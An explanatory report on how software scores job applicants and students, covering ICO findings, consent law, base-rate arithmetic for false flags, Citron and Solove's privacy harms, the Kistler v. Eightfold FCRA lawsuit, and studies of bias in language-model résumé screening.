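# Algorithmic decisions in hiring and education, and the privacy harms to applicants and students

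## How software decides about applicants and students, and what counts as a privacy harm

Algorithmic decision-making in hiring and education is the use of software to rank, score or flag job applicants and students, or to make predictions about them. Employers use it to sort applications, score tests and interviews, and choose whom a recruiter will meet. Schools and universities use it to monitor exams that students take at home, grade essays, scan messages for signs of danger, and predict who will fail or drop out. These tools both use and create personal data, because a score for "motivation" or a flag for suspected cheating becomes a new entry in a person's file, whether or not it is true.

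A vendor, usually a private company, builds the tool and often runs it on its own servers. The employer, school or university pays for it, chooses how to use it and acts on the result. The job applicant or student supplies the data and usually never deals with the vendor. The vendor and the institution can each leave responsibility to the other. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked into automated hiring during 2025. In the *Introduction* to its report, the ICO notes that vendors may design a tool to support decisions while employers use it to make them.

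### From data to decision

Most of these tools collect data, infer something from it, and then turn the inference into a score or a flag. A rule or a person then makes a decision, and somebody keeps the record.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 graduate training places and apprenticeships. Everyone who meets the basic requirements has to complete an assessment, which measures personality traits that the company considers desirable. Applicants therefore hand over their answers or game play as well as a résumé and a form. First-year university students are less aware of the data they hand over. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) reviews dropout predictors that use login patterns, time spent on tasks, family income and background, and movement around campus.

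The software then makes an inference, which is a new fact or guess about the person derived from the data. It infers "resilience" from the applicant's game play and "low motivation" from the student's declining logins. An inference can go wrong because the applicant is more resilient than the game suggests, or because resilience in a game has little to do with the job. It can also bring in information nobody asked for. A graduation year, for example, is a good guide to age. A data item that stands in for a protected trait in this way is called a proxy.

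The software then turns the inference into a score, a number or grade that rates the person or predicts something about them. When it checks for misconduct or danger, it more often produces a flag, which marks someone's conduct or text that looks suspicious and needs review.

A score affects an applicant or student only when a person acts on it or the software compares it with a cut-off. For example, applicants who score above 70 might go on to an interview while the rest receive a rejection email, and students above a certain risk level might appear on an adviser's list. Some cut-offs do not use a score. The ICO describes yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, which remove people at the start. It does not count the result as a decision in the legal sense, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

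Human review of the software's output is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to overturn it, and a recruiter who bought the tool to avoid reading thousands of applications has little time. The ICO contacted 37 employers. Most of them thought it unlikely that their tools fell under the rules on automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 were probably letting software decide about candidates without meaningful human involvement. The ICO had chosen employers that already seemed likely to use such tools, and they took part voluntarily, so the proportion can't be generalised to all employers. The finding does show that employers can be mistaken about what their own systems do. The ICO saw the conflict between speed and meaningful review most clearly when candidates were rejected.

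Finally, the employer, the vendor or both may keep the applicant's answers and score, and the student's risk label may stay in a file that later teachers open. Neither the applicant nor the student can easily find this out. Most of the privacy notices the ICO read were too general to tell candidates how the employer would process their information, and some only referred them to another company's policy.

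Software can handle large numbers of job applications quickly and consistently, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). Employers also told the regulator that they hired faster and kept staff longer, though these are their own accounts. For *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), Revealing Reality ran online focus groups with 33 job seekers on the ICO's behalf. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports that participants were generally comfortable with software that filters résumés and accepted that it might reduce bias. They worried that it might also introduce new bias, and they were particularly wary of profiling through online behavioral assessments.

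### Why refusal is seldom a real option

An applicant can decline to take an assessment, but will then not get the job. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and it counts only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent is not valid if a person has no real choice, feels compelled to agree, or would suffer for refusing. The Board considers it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees", since people who depend on an employer can hardly refuse without fearing the consequences.

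The Board allows exceptions when people can refuse without being disadvantaged. An employer may ask staff to appear in the background of a film if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. A public school may ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine if those who refuse are not disadvantaged. Scored hiring tests and monitored exams almost never qualify, because the job or the grade depends on them.

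Schools add a further problem, since attendance is usually compulsory. *Consent in Schools*, a December 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the choices open to a parent who objects to a school's technology. Another school may be too far away, or the same authority may run it with the same systems. Private schools charge fees, home schooling takes money, skill and time, and keeping the child at home can lead to prosecution.

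A school in the Swedish municipality of Skellefteå tested facial recognition for taking attendance. According to Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use*, the trial covered 22 students over three weeks, and the parents had agreed to it. The Swedish data protection authority (DPA) still fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros. In *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), the DPA explained that consent was not a valid legal basis because of the clear imbalance between the students and the body that controlled their data. It also found that the school had not properly assessed the risks beforehand.

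Doubtful consent does not by itself stop an employer or school from using a tool, because the law offers other grounds. The ICO explains that since February 2026, UK organizations have been able to make fully automated decisions on almost any of those grounds, including their own "legitimate interests", if they provide certain safeguards and the decision does not rest on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When an institution does not need people's agreement, their protection has to come from limits on what it may do and from their rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review.

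### False positives and base rates

How often a flag is right depends on the tool and on how common the thing it looks for is. The second factor is easy to overlook.

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 20 of them cheat. A tool correctly flags half of the cheaters (10 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 others (49 people). Of the 59 people flagged, 17% cheated.

The 49 are false positives, people whom the tool flagged although they had done nothing wrong. The 20 in 1,000, or 2%, is the base rate, the share of the group to whom the thing in question applies before anyone uses a tool. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool clears 95% of honest students. An instructor who took this to mean that a flagged student is 95% likely to have cheated would be badly wrong, since for these 59 students the figure is 17%. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of cheats the tool catches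 and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the tool caught all 20 cheats, it would flag 69 people, and still only 29% of them would have cheated. If it caught half the cheats, as before, but flagged 1% of honest students instead of 5%, about half of its flags would be correct. When a tool is used to detect something rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of its flags more than catching more cases does.

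The same tool's warnings are more often correct where the base rate is high. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students will drop out, and software with the same error rates tries to predict which. It correctly flags 150 of them and wrongly flags 35 other students, so 81% of its warnings are correct. A mistaken dropout warning may also do less harm than a mistaken cheating flag, because it may lead to an unneeded call from an adviser rather than a misconduct hearing.

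This calculation is difficult in hiring because an employer sees how the people it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have performed.

### Citron and Solove's seven kinds of harm

An applicant who hands over data and then objects to what is done with it does not fit well with the everyday idea of a privacy violation, which is a leak that lets someone learn what they should not have. In *Privacy Harms*, the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022) propose a broader account. They treat harms as injuries, losses or setbacks that leave people or society worse off, and sort those that come from handling personal data into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms.

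Citron and Solove wrote with judges in mind. To sue in a US federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, and in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) the Supreme Court applied this rule even where Congress had given people a right to sue without proof of damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked people as potential terrorists. The Court held that most of the 8,185 people in the case had suffered no concrete injury, because the bureau had not sent their reports to any outside business. By that reasoning, a damaging error in a vendor's database has harmed nobody if no one has read it. Citron and Solove compare this to saying that cancer does no harm until it spreads.

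Physical harm is bodily injury or death. The data broker Docusearch had someone telephone a woman named Amy Boyer under a pretext to find out where she worked, then sold the address to a man who went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court ruled that brokers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people whose details they sell. An applicant's résumé contains the same kind of information, including a current employer, a telephone number, and often a home address.

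Economic harm is the loss of money or of something with a money value. An identity thief who gets an application form can take out a credit card in the applicant's name. Courts readily accept the stolen sum as harm. They are much less willing to count the weeks the applicant spends repairing the damage, and Citron and Solove could not find any privacy case that recognized this kind of lost time.

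Thomas Robins, the plaintiff in *Spokeo*, sued over a form of reputational harm. A website's report on him wrongly stated that he was married and had professional degrees. US law can treat such a report as a consumer report, meaning a third party's report on a person that others use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. The Supreme Court doubted that every error matters and gave a wrong zip code as an example of a harmless one. Citron and Solove respond that a zip code can be used to guess a person's race, religion and income. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges found that Robins had a real injury, partly because employers rely on these reports.

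Psychological harm covers distress, such as fear or humiliation, and disturbance, such as a stream of unwanted calls. One of the 49 honest students in the exam example suffers distress while she waits to hear whether the university believes her, even if it later clears her.

Autonomy harm happens when someone restricts or undermines a person's choices. Citron and Solove divide it into coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, in which people hold back from lawful activities such as speaking freely. Their examples of failure to inform come from hiring. When Robertson applied to Allied Solutions, the company obtained a background check on her but did not give her the legally required copy. The appeals court held that this harmed her, since even an accurate report may leave out facts that put an applicant in a better light. In a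 similar case against Philadelphia's transit authority, applicants had received neither the reports nor a notice of their legal rights. The court let them sue over the reports but not over the notice, reasoning that they must have known their rights because they had sued in time. Citron and Solove point out that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever enforce the duty to give notice.

Discrimination harm disadvantages people because of sex, race, age, disability or a similar characteristic. Citron and Solove imagine a hiring service that scores candidates partly on intimate data collected elsewhere, such as records of painful periods or infertility. A woman who received a low score would have no way of knowing why. This kind of harm may show up only in group statistics such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

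The last type is damage to relationships that depend on trust. For example, a student might tell a school counselor about trouble at home, later learn that the counselor's note was used to calculate a risk score, and stop talking to the counselor. Some courts have recognized a duty of confidentiality between school and student, though the law is patchy.

One event can cause several of these harms, and what counts as a harm is open to dispute. James Cooper and Joshua Wright, whose criticism Citron and Solove discuss, argue that surprise alone should not count. If a smart oven's app unexpectedly shares cooking data, they say, the market or the courts can deal with it. Citron and Solove reply that a market cannot work when buyers do not know what they are agreeing to. This reply is stronger for applicants and students, who seldom choose the tool. The list may also be too short. *Beyond the Legal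 Lens* (2025) draws on privacy incidents described by technology users, who reported harms that the seven types leave out, such as losing a sense of psychological safety.

### Privacy as a shield

Legal scholars drew up the seven types from cases and argument, while Gajavalli and colleagues asked students. They propose that privacy is best understood as protection against harms from the use of personal data, whether or not the data were ever secret, and they tested this idea in an online survey of 400 people at US colleges and universities.

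The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consider either software that predicts who will drop out of a course or software that picks job candidates. Participants read that the software could infer six kinds of information about them, namely demographics, personality, emotional state, motivation, creativity and problem-solving, and physical or cognitive impairment. For each kind, they rated 14 possible harms, including bias, stereotyping, manipulation, stress, wrong inference and invasion of privacy, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree that it could happen) to +2 (strongly agree).

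Participants generally expected nearly all of the harms in both hiring and dropout prediction when the data concerned demographics, emotional state or impairment. They considered the use of data on motivation and problem-solving harmful for predicting dropout but mostly acceptable for hiring, perhaps because an employer's interest in these traits is easier to see. Participants mostly disagreed that the data were inherently private, except for emotional state and impairment. They still expected the use of demographic data to stereotype people and produce biased decisions, so a rule that protects only private information would not address those concerns.

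Group differences were less consistent. Women expected more harm than men from dropout prediction, for example rating the risk of bias from inferred impairment at 1.10 compared with 0.56 for men, but the hiring version showed no significant difference between them. Older participants tended to worry more than those aged 18 to 24. The paper's introduction also reports more concern among non-white participants, but in 14 of the 18 racial differences it lists as significant, white participants expected more harm. The study made several hundred comparisons, and some reported p-values are close to or above 0.05, so the smaller gaps deserve little weight.

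Gajavalli and colleagues also report that participants' answers to the 14 items were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 for the dropout version. A single underlying factor accounted for 50% to 66% of the variation across the two versions. The researchers conclude that the items measure one thing, privacy harm, but the figures would look much the same if participants had simply liked or disliked the software and answered all 14 questions accordingly.

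To test the list of 14 harms against real events, the researchers took 36 incidents in education and employment from a public database of AI failures and found that 35 fitted at least one harm. The incidents ranged from attention tracking in classrooms to a fake racist video that students made, and a list that covers all of these is broad enough to fit nearly anything. It is useful for naming what people fear. The survey recorded only what students thought could happen, so it does not show how often any of the harms occurs.

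## Résumé screening and profiles compiled from outside sources

Résumé screening is often the first time software scores an applicant, and it can happen before anyone at the company has read the application. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) puts the share of companies using AI in hiring at 87%, while a Resume.org survey of 1,399 workers found 57%. The plaintiffs' law firm Outten & Golden cites the survey on its case page, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. Both figures include uses of AI other than ranking résumés.

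### From résumé to ranked list

The software begins by parsing the résumé, or splitting its text into fields such as employer, job title, dates, degrees and skills. Errors at this stage affect every later step. If the parser misses a job because the applicant listed it in a side column, the software treats her as having less experience than she has. She may never find out, because the recruiter works from the parsed profile, which she doesn't see.

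The software then compares the résumé with the job description, and the simplest way to do so is to count keywords. Suppose an advertisement asks for Python, SQL, forecasting and retail experience, and the résumé lists Python, SQL, "demand prediction" and "supermarkets". A keyword tool finds two of the four terms. Text-similarity tools turn each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculate how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

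similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If the vectors only record which terms appear, *a* · *b* is 2 and each vector has a length of 2, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The applicant scores no higher than she did with the keyword count. A language model does better because it has learned from large amounts of text that "forecasting" and "demand prediction" appear in similar contexts, so it gives them similar vectors, known as embeddings. Her similarity rises even though she used different words from the advertisement. But nobody can now point to a missing keyword as the reason for a low score.

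Eightfold AI, of Santa Clara, California, sells a hiring platform that combines several of these methods. Its customers include Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the company's marketing and from a post by one of its engineers. Outten & Golden's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed against the company, quotes the post at length. According to the engineer, the software turns job descriptions and applicants' profiles into embeddings, which it uses to identify people who may have similar abilities, such as a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer.

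Next, the software measures how much the applicant's skills overlap with those the job needs, and compares her recent job titles with the vacant one. It also compares her with the hiring manager and with high performers who have held the job. As the plaintiffs' lawyers read the post, the software measures how similar her past employers are in "look and feel" to the hiring company, and her "hireability", meaning how likely she is to join a company like this one. On that reading, an applicant could lose points because the software predicts that she would turn the job down.

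Finally, a model combines the features to predict the applicant's "likelihood of success". Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job, with records of how each turned out. The company's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of these outcomes. To the extent that the model learned from these decisions by recruiters and managers, a high score means that the applicant resembles people whom employers picked before, and is much weaker evidence of whether those people did the job well.

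The result is the Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Eightfold emphasizes that it rates the fit between a candidate and one particular job, so the same applicant might score 4.5 for one vacancy and 2 for another. The scale has only eleven values, so if 2,000 people apply, about 180 on average share each score. The software sorts the list by score, and a recruiter with time for 40 applications may never get past the top group. Applicants the recruiter doesn't reach are effectively rejected, even if the employer has set no threshold.

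### Data from outside the application

Some screening tools evaluate only what the applicant sent, such as her résumé, application form and answers to questions. She can at least check the material she supplied. Other tools use data from outside sources, and the effect on her depends on how the data are used.

A vendor can train its model on other people's career histories. This data affects how the software weighs an applicant's degree or job titles, but it adds no new facts about her. An employer can supply records of its successful staff for comparison. The vendor can also add outside information to the applicant's profile, a practice known as enrichment. For instance, it may scrape (automatically copy) her pages on networking sites. The employer may then learn things she left out of her application, perhaps on purpose.

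Enrichment can also introduce errors. The software may match an applicant to the wrong accounts if, for example, another engineer in her city shares her name. An old page may show a job title that she has since corrected elsewhere. Programmers whose employers keep their code private will have little to show on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a model could wrongly classify them as inexperienced. Even when the information is accurate and the applicant posted it publicly herself, she may not have expected a vendor to collect it for an employer. Citron and Solove count such thwarted expectations as a harm to autonomy.

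### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a vendor of screening software, rather than the employers that turned them down. They filed the suit in a California state court on January 20, 2026. They claim that Eightfold compiles reports on applicants without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law, or a similar California law. They do not need to prove discrimination, which is the issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against another screening software vendor. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose job applications Eightfold's tools evaluated within the legal time limits.

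Outten & Golden, the plaintiffs' law firm, says that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with the employer's records, data about comparable employees at other companies, and public information about the applicant's professional life, such as blogs, publications and conference appearances. The best support for this comes from Eightfold's own documents. One brochure names LinkedIn, Crunchbase and GitHub among the public sources that its platform analyzes, and the firm says Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that it uses such sites to build candidates' profiles. The firm also reproduces a diagram from an Eightfold patent that shows public data flowing into the system, though the product Eightfold sells may not match the patent.

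Other allegations have less support. Kistler and Bhaumik claim that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies, but they do so "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. The plaintiffs also point out that Eightfold's privacy policy lists inferences about an applicant's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" among the personal data it collects. This wording closely follows the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Companies often copy the Act's categories into their policies, so the list is better evidence of what Eightfold allows itself to do than of its actual practice.

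The law firm Akin reports in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) that Eightfold's platform labels applicants as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold makes predictions about personality. However, the engineer's description of the Match Score includes no personality traits among its features, so it is unclear whether such labels would affect the score or only appear beside it.

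Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. Around December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a link that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview for either, or for any other job she had applied for through Eightfold. Bhaumik has more than ten years of experience in project management. In July 2025 she applied to Microsoft for a job as a senior technical program manager in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. She applied to Microsoft again in December and did not get an interview.

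Neither woman reports her score or identifies a specific mistake in what Eightfold held about her. They had no way to see that information, which is partly what the lawsuit is about. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me", Kistler told the *New York Times*, as National Law Review reports. Without the records, nobody outside the companies can tell why Microsoft's rejection came so fast. A low Match Score, a fixed rule about qualifications, or a recruiter who had already found someone would each explain it.

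Eightfold denies the allegations. It has stated that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) also quotes this reply. The statement is hard to reconcile with a brochure that advertises data from public websites, unless Eightfold uses the public data only to train its model and leaves them out of individual profiles. "Intentionally shared" could also cover a public LinkedIn page that the applicant never sent to the employer.

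### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Congress passed the FCRA when companies were compiling files on the private lives of people who wanted credit, insurance or work. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described one company with files on 45 million people. The files included notes on drinking and adultery, gathered largely by talking to neighbors.

Before ordering an ordinary background check, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a consumer report on her, and she must authorize this. The consumer reporting agency, the company that prepares the report, may supply it only after the employer certifies that it has taken these steps, will follow the rules on rejecting applicants and will not use the report to break discrimination law. Before rejecting her because of something in the report, the employer must send her a copy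 and a description of her rights so that she can correct any errors. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer then waits a reasonable period and, if it still rejects her, sends a second notice.

The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. On request, it must show people the information it holds on them and where it came from, and it must investigate entries they dispute. It generally must leave out unfavorable information more than seven years old, except criminal convictions. A person can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a financial loss. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act imposes similar duties and sets a minimum recovery of $10,000 for someone who sues alone, but not for class actions.

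Kistler and Bhaumik allege that they received no separate disclosure, no copy of a report and no chance to dispute one, and that Eightfold never obtained the required certifications from PayPal or Microsoft. National Law Review suggests that damages could grow quickly because Eightfold's database covers a billion profiles. However, only applicants whom the tools evaluated could claim, and the plaintiffs say that only Eightfold can count them. Damages of $100 each for a million such applicants would total $100 million.

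Applying these duties to match scores would affect hiring more than applying them to background checks does, because employers usually run background checks on only a few finalists, while match scores cover everyone who applies. An employer that rejected 980 of 1,000 applicants partly because of their scores would have to send each of them a copy and wait for corrections. Some employers might stop using such scores rather than do this.

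Some of these rights would help applicants more than others. The FCRA's general right to see one's file has an exception for "risk scores or predictors", so a vendor might not have to reveal a match score. The copy of the report that an employer must send before rejecting an applicant would be more useful, because it would include the score. The right to dispute errors works best for facts, such as a past job that the software missed, since an applicant can hardly prove that she would have succeeded in a job she did not get.

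### Whether a match score is a consumer report

The FCRA defines a consumer report broadly, as any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", among other things, and that someone uses or expects to use in a decision such as hiring. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly engages, for a fee, in "assembling or evaluating" information about people to supply such reports to others.

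A match score fits much of the Fair Credit Reporting Act's (FCRA) definition of a consumer report. It describes an applicant's abilities and prospects to an employer and helps the employer decide whom to interview. Most of the argument is about whether Eightfold or the employer assembles and evaluates the information. Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyzes information from applicants for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

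Jon Polenberg, a trial lawyer who represents businesses, supports this position. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), he proposes that courts ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran. He points out that a company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He also argues that Eightfold's software produces a score only when an application or an employer triggers it, so the developer never chooses whom to assess.

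The database comparison is fair for a tool that only stores and sorts what the employer already has. The argument about triggers is weaker, because the FCRA plainly covers background-check companies, which also wait for an employer to order a report and do not choose its subject. The answers to Polenberg's own questions could also favor the applicants if Eightfold gathers data itself. He acknowledges that the marketing materials he relies on are not sworn evidence, and neither is the marketing that the plaintiffs quote.

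In its defense, Eightfold can cite *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), in which a couple sued the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Lenders used its software to check whether Fannie Mae would buy a loan, and the software had wrongly treated the couple's earlier sale of a house as a foreclosure. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it supplied the tool and the lenders assembled and evaluated the information. Federal trial courts in California must follow that decision, but the state's own courts do not have to. Kistler and Bhaumik can answer that Eightfold does more than license a tool. They allege that it collects outside data, keeps applicants' information after they apply, and can then use that information to evaluate other people for other employers.

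According to National Law Review, Eightfold might also rely on an exemption for information that concerns only the dealings between a person and whoever makes the report. The exemption would cover a shop that tells a lender how a customer paid the shop's own bills. It does not seem to cover a score that draws on other people's careers or on websites that the applicant did not submit.

ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress enacted the Fair Credit Reporting Act long before algorithmic hiring, and Polenberg thinks that legislators, not judges, should update it. But computers were already a worry in 1970, so the law's age does not settle whether it covers these tools. The plaintiffs quote a warning from the congressional debate that data banks could reduce a person's life to "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

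If the court follows the ordinary meaning of these definitions, whether a vendor adds outside data to applicants' profiles is likely to matter most. A vendor that adds scraped facts to a profile and passes the result to an employer looks much like a background-check company, while one that scores only the submitted résumé, on the employer's instructions, looks more like Fannie Mae. Vendors that train on outside data but keep them out of individual profiles are the hardest to classify.

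### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the federal court

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that helps enforce the FCRA, addressed these cases in a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores. According to the circular, as Outten & Golden quote it, a developer could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it used public data or other employers' records to generate scores, or just collected data about people to train a scoring algorithm. On this view, Eightfold might be a consumer reporting agency even if it never scraped an applicant's page.

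The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, under the Trump administration. Epstein Becker Green points out that this does not change the statute, which the court has to interpret for itself. The withdrawal may still matter for damages, because statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 are available only for willful violations. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not willfully violate the FCRA if it acts on a reasonable but mistaken reading of an unclear provision. The plaintiffs cite the circular as a sign that Eightfold should have known better, but all the applications they describe in detail were made after it was withdrawn.

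Another change at the CFPB could affect the claim under California law. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the agency issued an interpretation under which the FCRA generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. Eightfold could cite the interpretation against the California statute, but the argument would be awkward because the company also maintains that its product has nothing to do with consumer reporting.

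Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for Northern California in March 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on August 4. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its account around the start of September.

Because the case moved to federal court, the applicants must also show a concrete injury. They allege that Eightfold passed its evaluations of them to PayPal and Microsoft. If it did, they have a stronger case for injury than most of the people in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, whose reports the credit bureau never sent to anyone else. If the judge found no concrete injury, she would have to send the case back to state court, where it could continue.

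On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A ruling for Kistler and Bhaumik would therefore leave open whether Eightfold adds outside data to applicants' profiles. Their lawyers could then demand the company's internal records, including whatever it holds on the two women.

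## Traits inferred from what applicants submit

Software that scores only an applicant's résumé can still act on facts the applicant left out, through proxies such as graduation year. An applicant who lists a bachelor's degree from 1995 was probably born around 1973, since most people who go straight from school to college graduate at about 22.

Judges have also used graduation dates to infer age. In an age discrimination case against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, the court needed a way to find applicants over 40 whose ages the employers might not have recorded. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that she expected graduation years and employment histories to be available for many of them. She cited an earlier lawsuit in which the court had told the parties to work out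 how to use graduation dates in Google's applicant database for the same purpose.

Screening software can put older applicants at a disadvantage without calculating anyone's age. If the employers in its training data mostly picked recent graduates, the model learns to give older degrees less weight. This can happen even if the model has no age field and nobody at the vendor intended the result.

### From an employment gap to a disability

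Few proxies are as strong as a graduation year. A long employment gap is a weaker clue. Bayes' theorem, the rule used in the earlier exam calculation, shows how much such a gap reveals.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them (10%) have a disability. Long gaps appear on the résumés of 40% of the disabled applicants (40 people) and 10% of the other 900 (90 people). These numbers are invented for illustration. Of the 130 applicants with a gap, 40 have a disability, which is 31%. The formula for the share of correct flags gives the same result, with *b* as the share of applicants who have a disability, and *c* and *f* as the shares of disabled and other applicants who have a gap:

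0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.31.

The gap raises the probability that an applicant has a disability from 10% to 31%. Without a gap, the probability falls to 60 in 870, or about 7%.

Several clues in a résumé can together support a stronger inference about disability than any one of them. For example, if the odds that an applicant has a disability are 1 to 9 before anyone reads the résumé, and an employment gap is four times as common among disabled applicants, then a gap raises the odds to 4 to 9. If the résumé also shows a move to part-time work, and this is three times as common among disabled applicants, the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. This multiplication is correct only if the two clues are independent within each group. In practice they overlap, since people often return from a long absence part-time, so the true figure would be lower. But a résumé contains dozens of details,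 and a model can combine them all.

An employer that rejected everyone with an employment gap would remove 40% of the disabled applicants and 10% of the others. Most of those rejected, 90 out of 130, would have no disability, and may have raised children or lost a job in a recession. The gap is therefore a poor guide to any one applicant's health, but the rule is four times as likely to exclude a disabled applicant as anyone else.

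### Why deleting names and protected fields is not enough

An employer can hide names, dates of birth, gender and ethnicity so that the software can't use them directly, but the 1995 degree and the employment gap remain visible. Even if the employer also hides graduation years, the length of the applicant's work history gives a rough idea of her age. Deleting the work history would remove much of what the employer legitimately wants to know, because the same line on a résumé can reveal both experience and age.

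Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the software neutral to those terms but could not be sure it would not penalize others, and eventually abandoned the project.

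Language models are good at inferring personal traits from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave several models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and models could still infer many traits after an anonymization tool had removed obvious clues. Human annotators had worked out the correct answers, so the test left out people whose traits they could not determine. Résumés are less conversational than Reddit posts, but they list dates, places and schools in order.

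### Experiments with language models that screen résumés

A model that can infer a trait does not necessarily use it to score people. To test whether it does, researchers usually change the name on a résumé to suggest a different race or gender and compare the scores.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a given threshold, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. They would be hard to notice at one employer but could affect many people if thousands of employers used the same model.

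The way an employer sets up the task can affect a model's choice more than the applicant's name does. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a male-named and a female-named candidate with equivalent qualifications, across 70 professions. The models chose the female-named candidate in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions. Order had a larger effect than gender, as they chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time. When the models rated each résumé on its own, the gender difference was negligible.

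Telling a language model not to discriminate may not prevent bias in practice, although earlier research had suggested that it did. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. Clues such as college affiliations were enough to produce bias, which the models' written reasoning did not mention. Neutralizing the directions in the models' internal activations that corresponded to race and gender usually cut the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5.

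*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models showed less bias by gender and race, but that bias linked to educational background remained significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the college someone attended can be a proxy for race or class.

Results also differ on which groups the models disadvantage. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. These models favored white-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%. Chat models work differently and learn from different data. Developers also train them to avoid offensive answers, which may push their choices the other way. An employer therefore can't assume that a result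 for one model applies to another.

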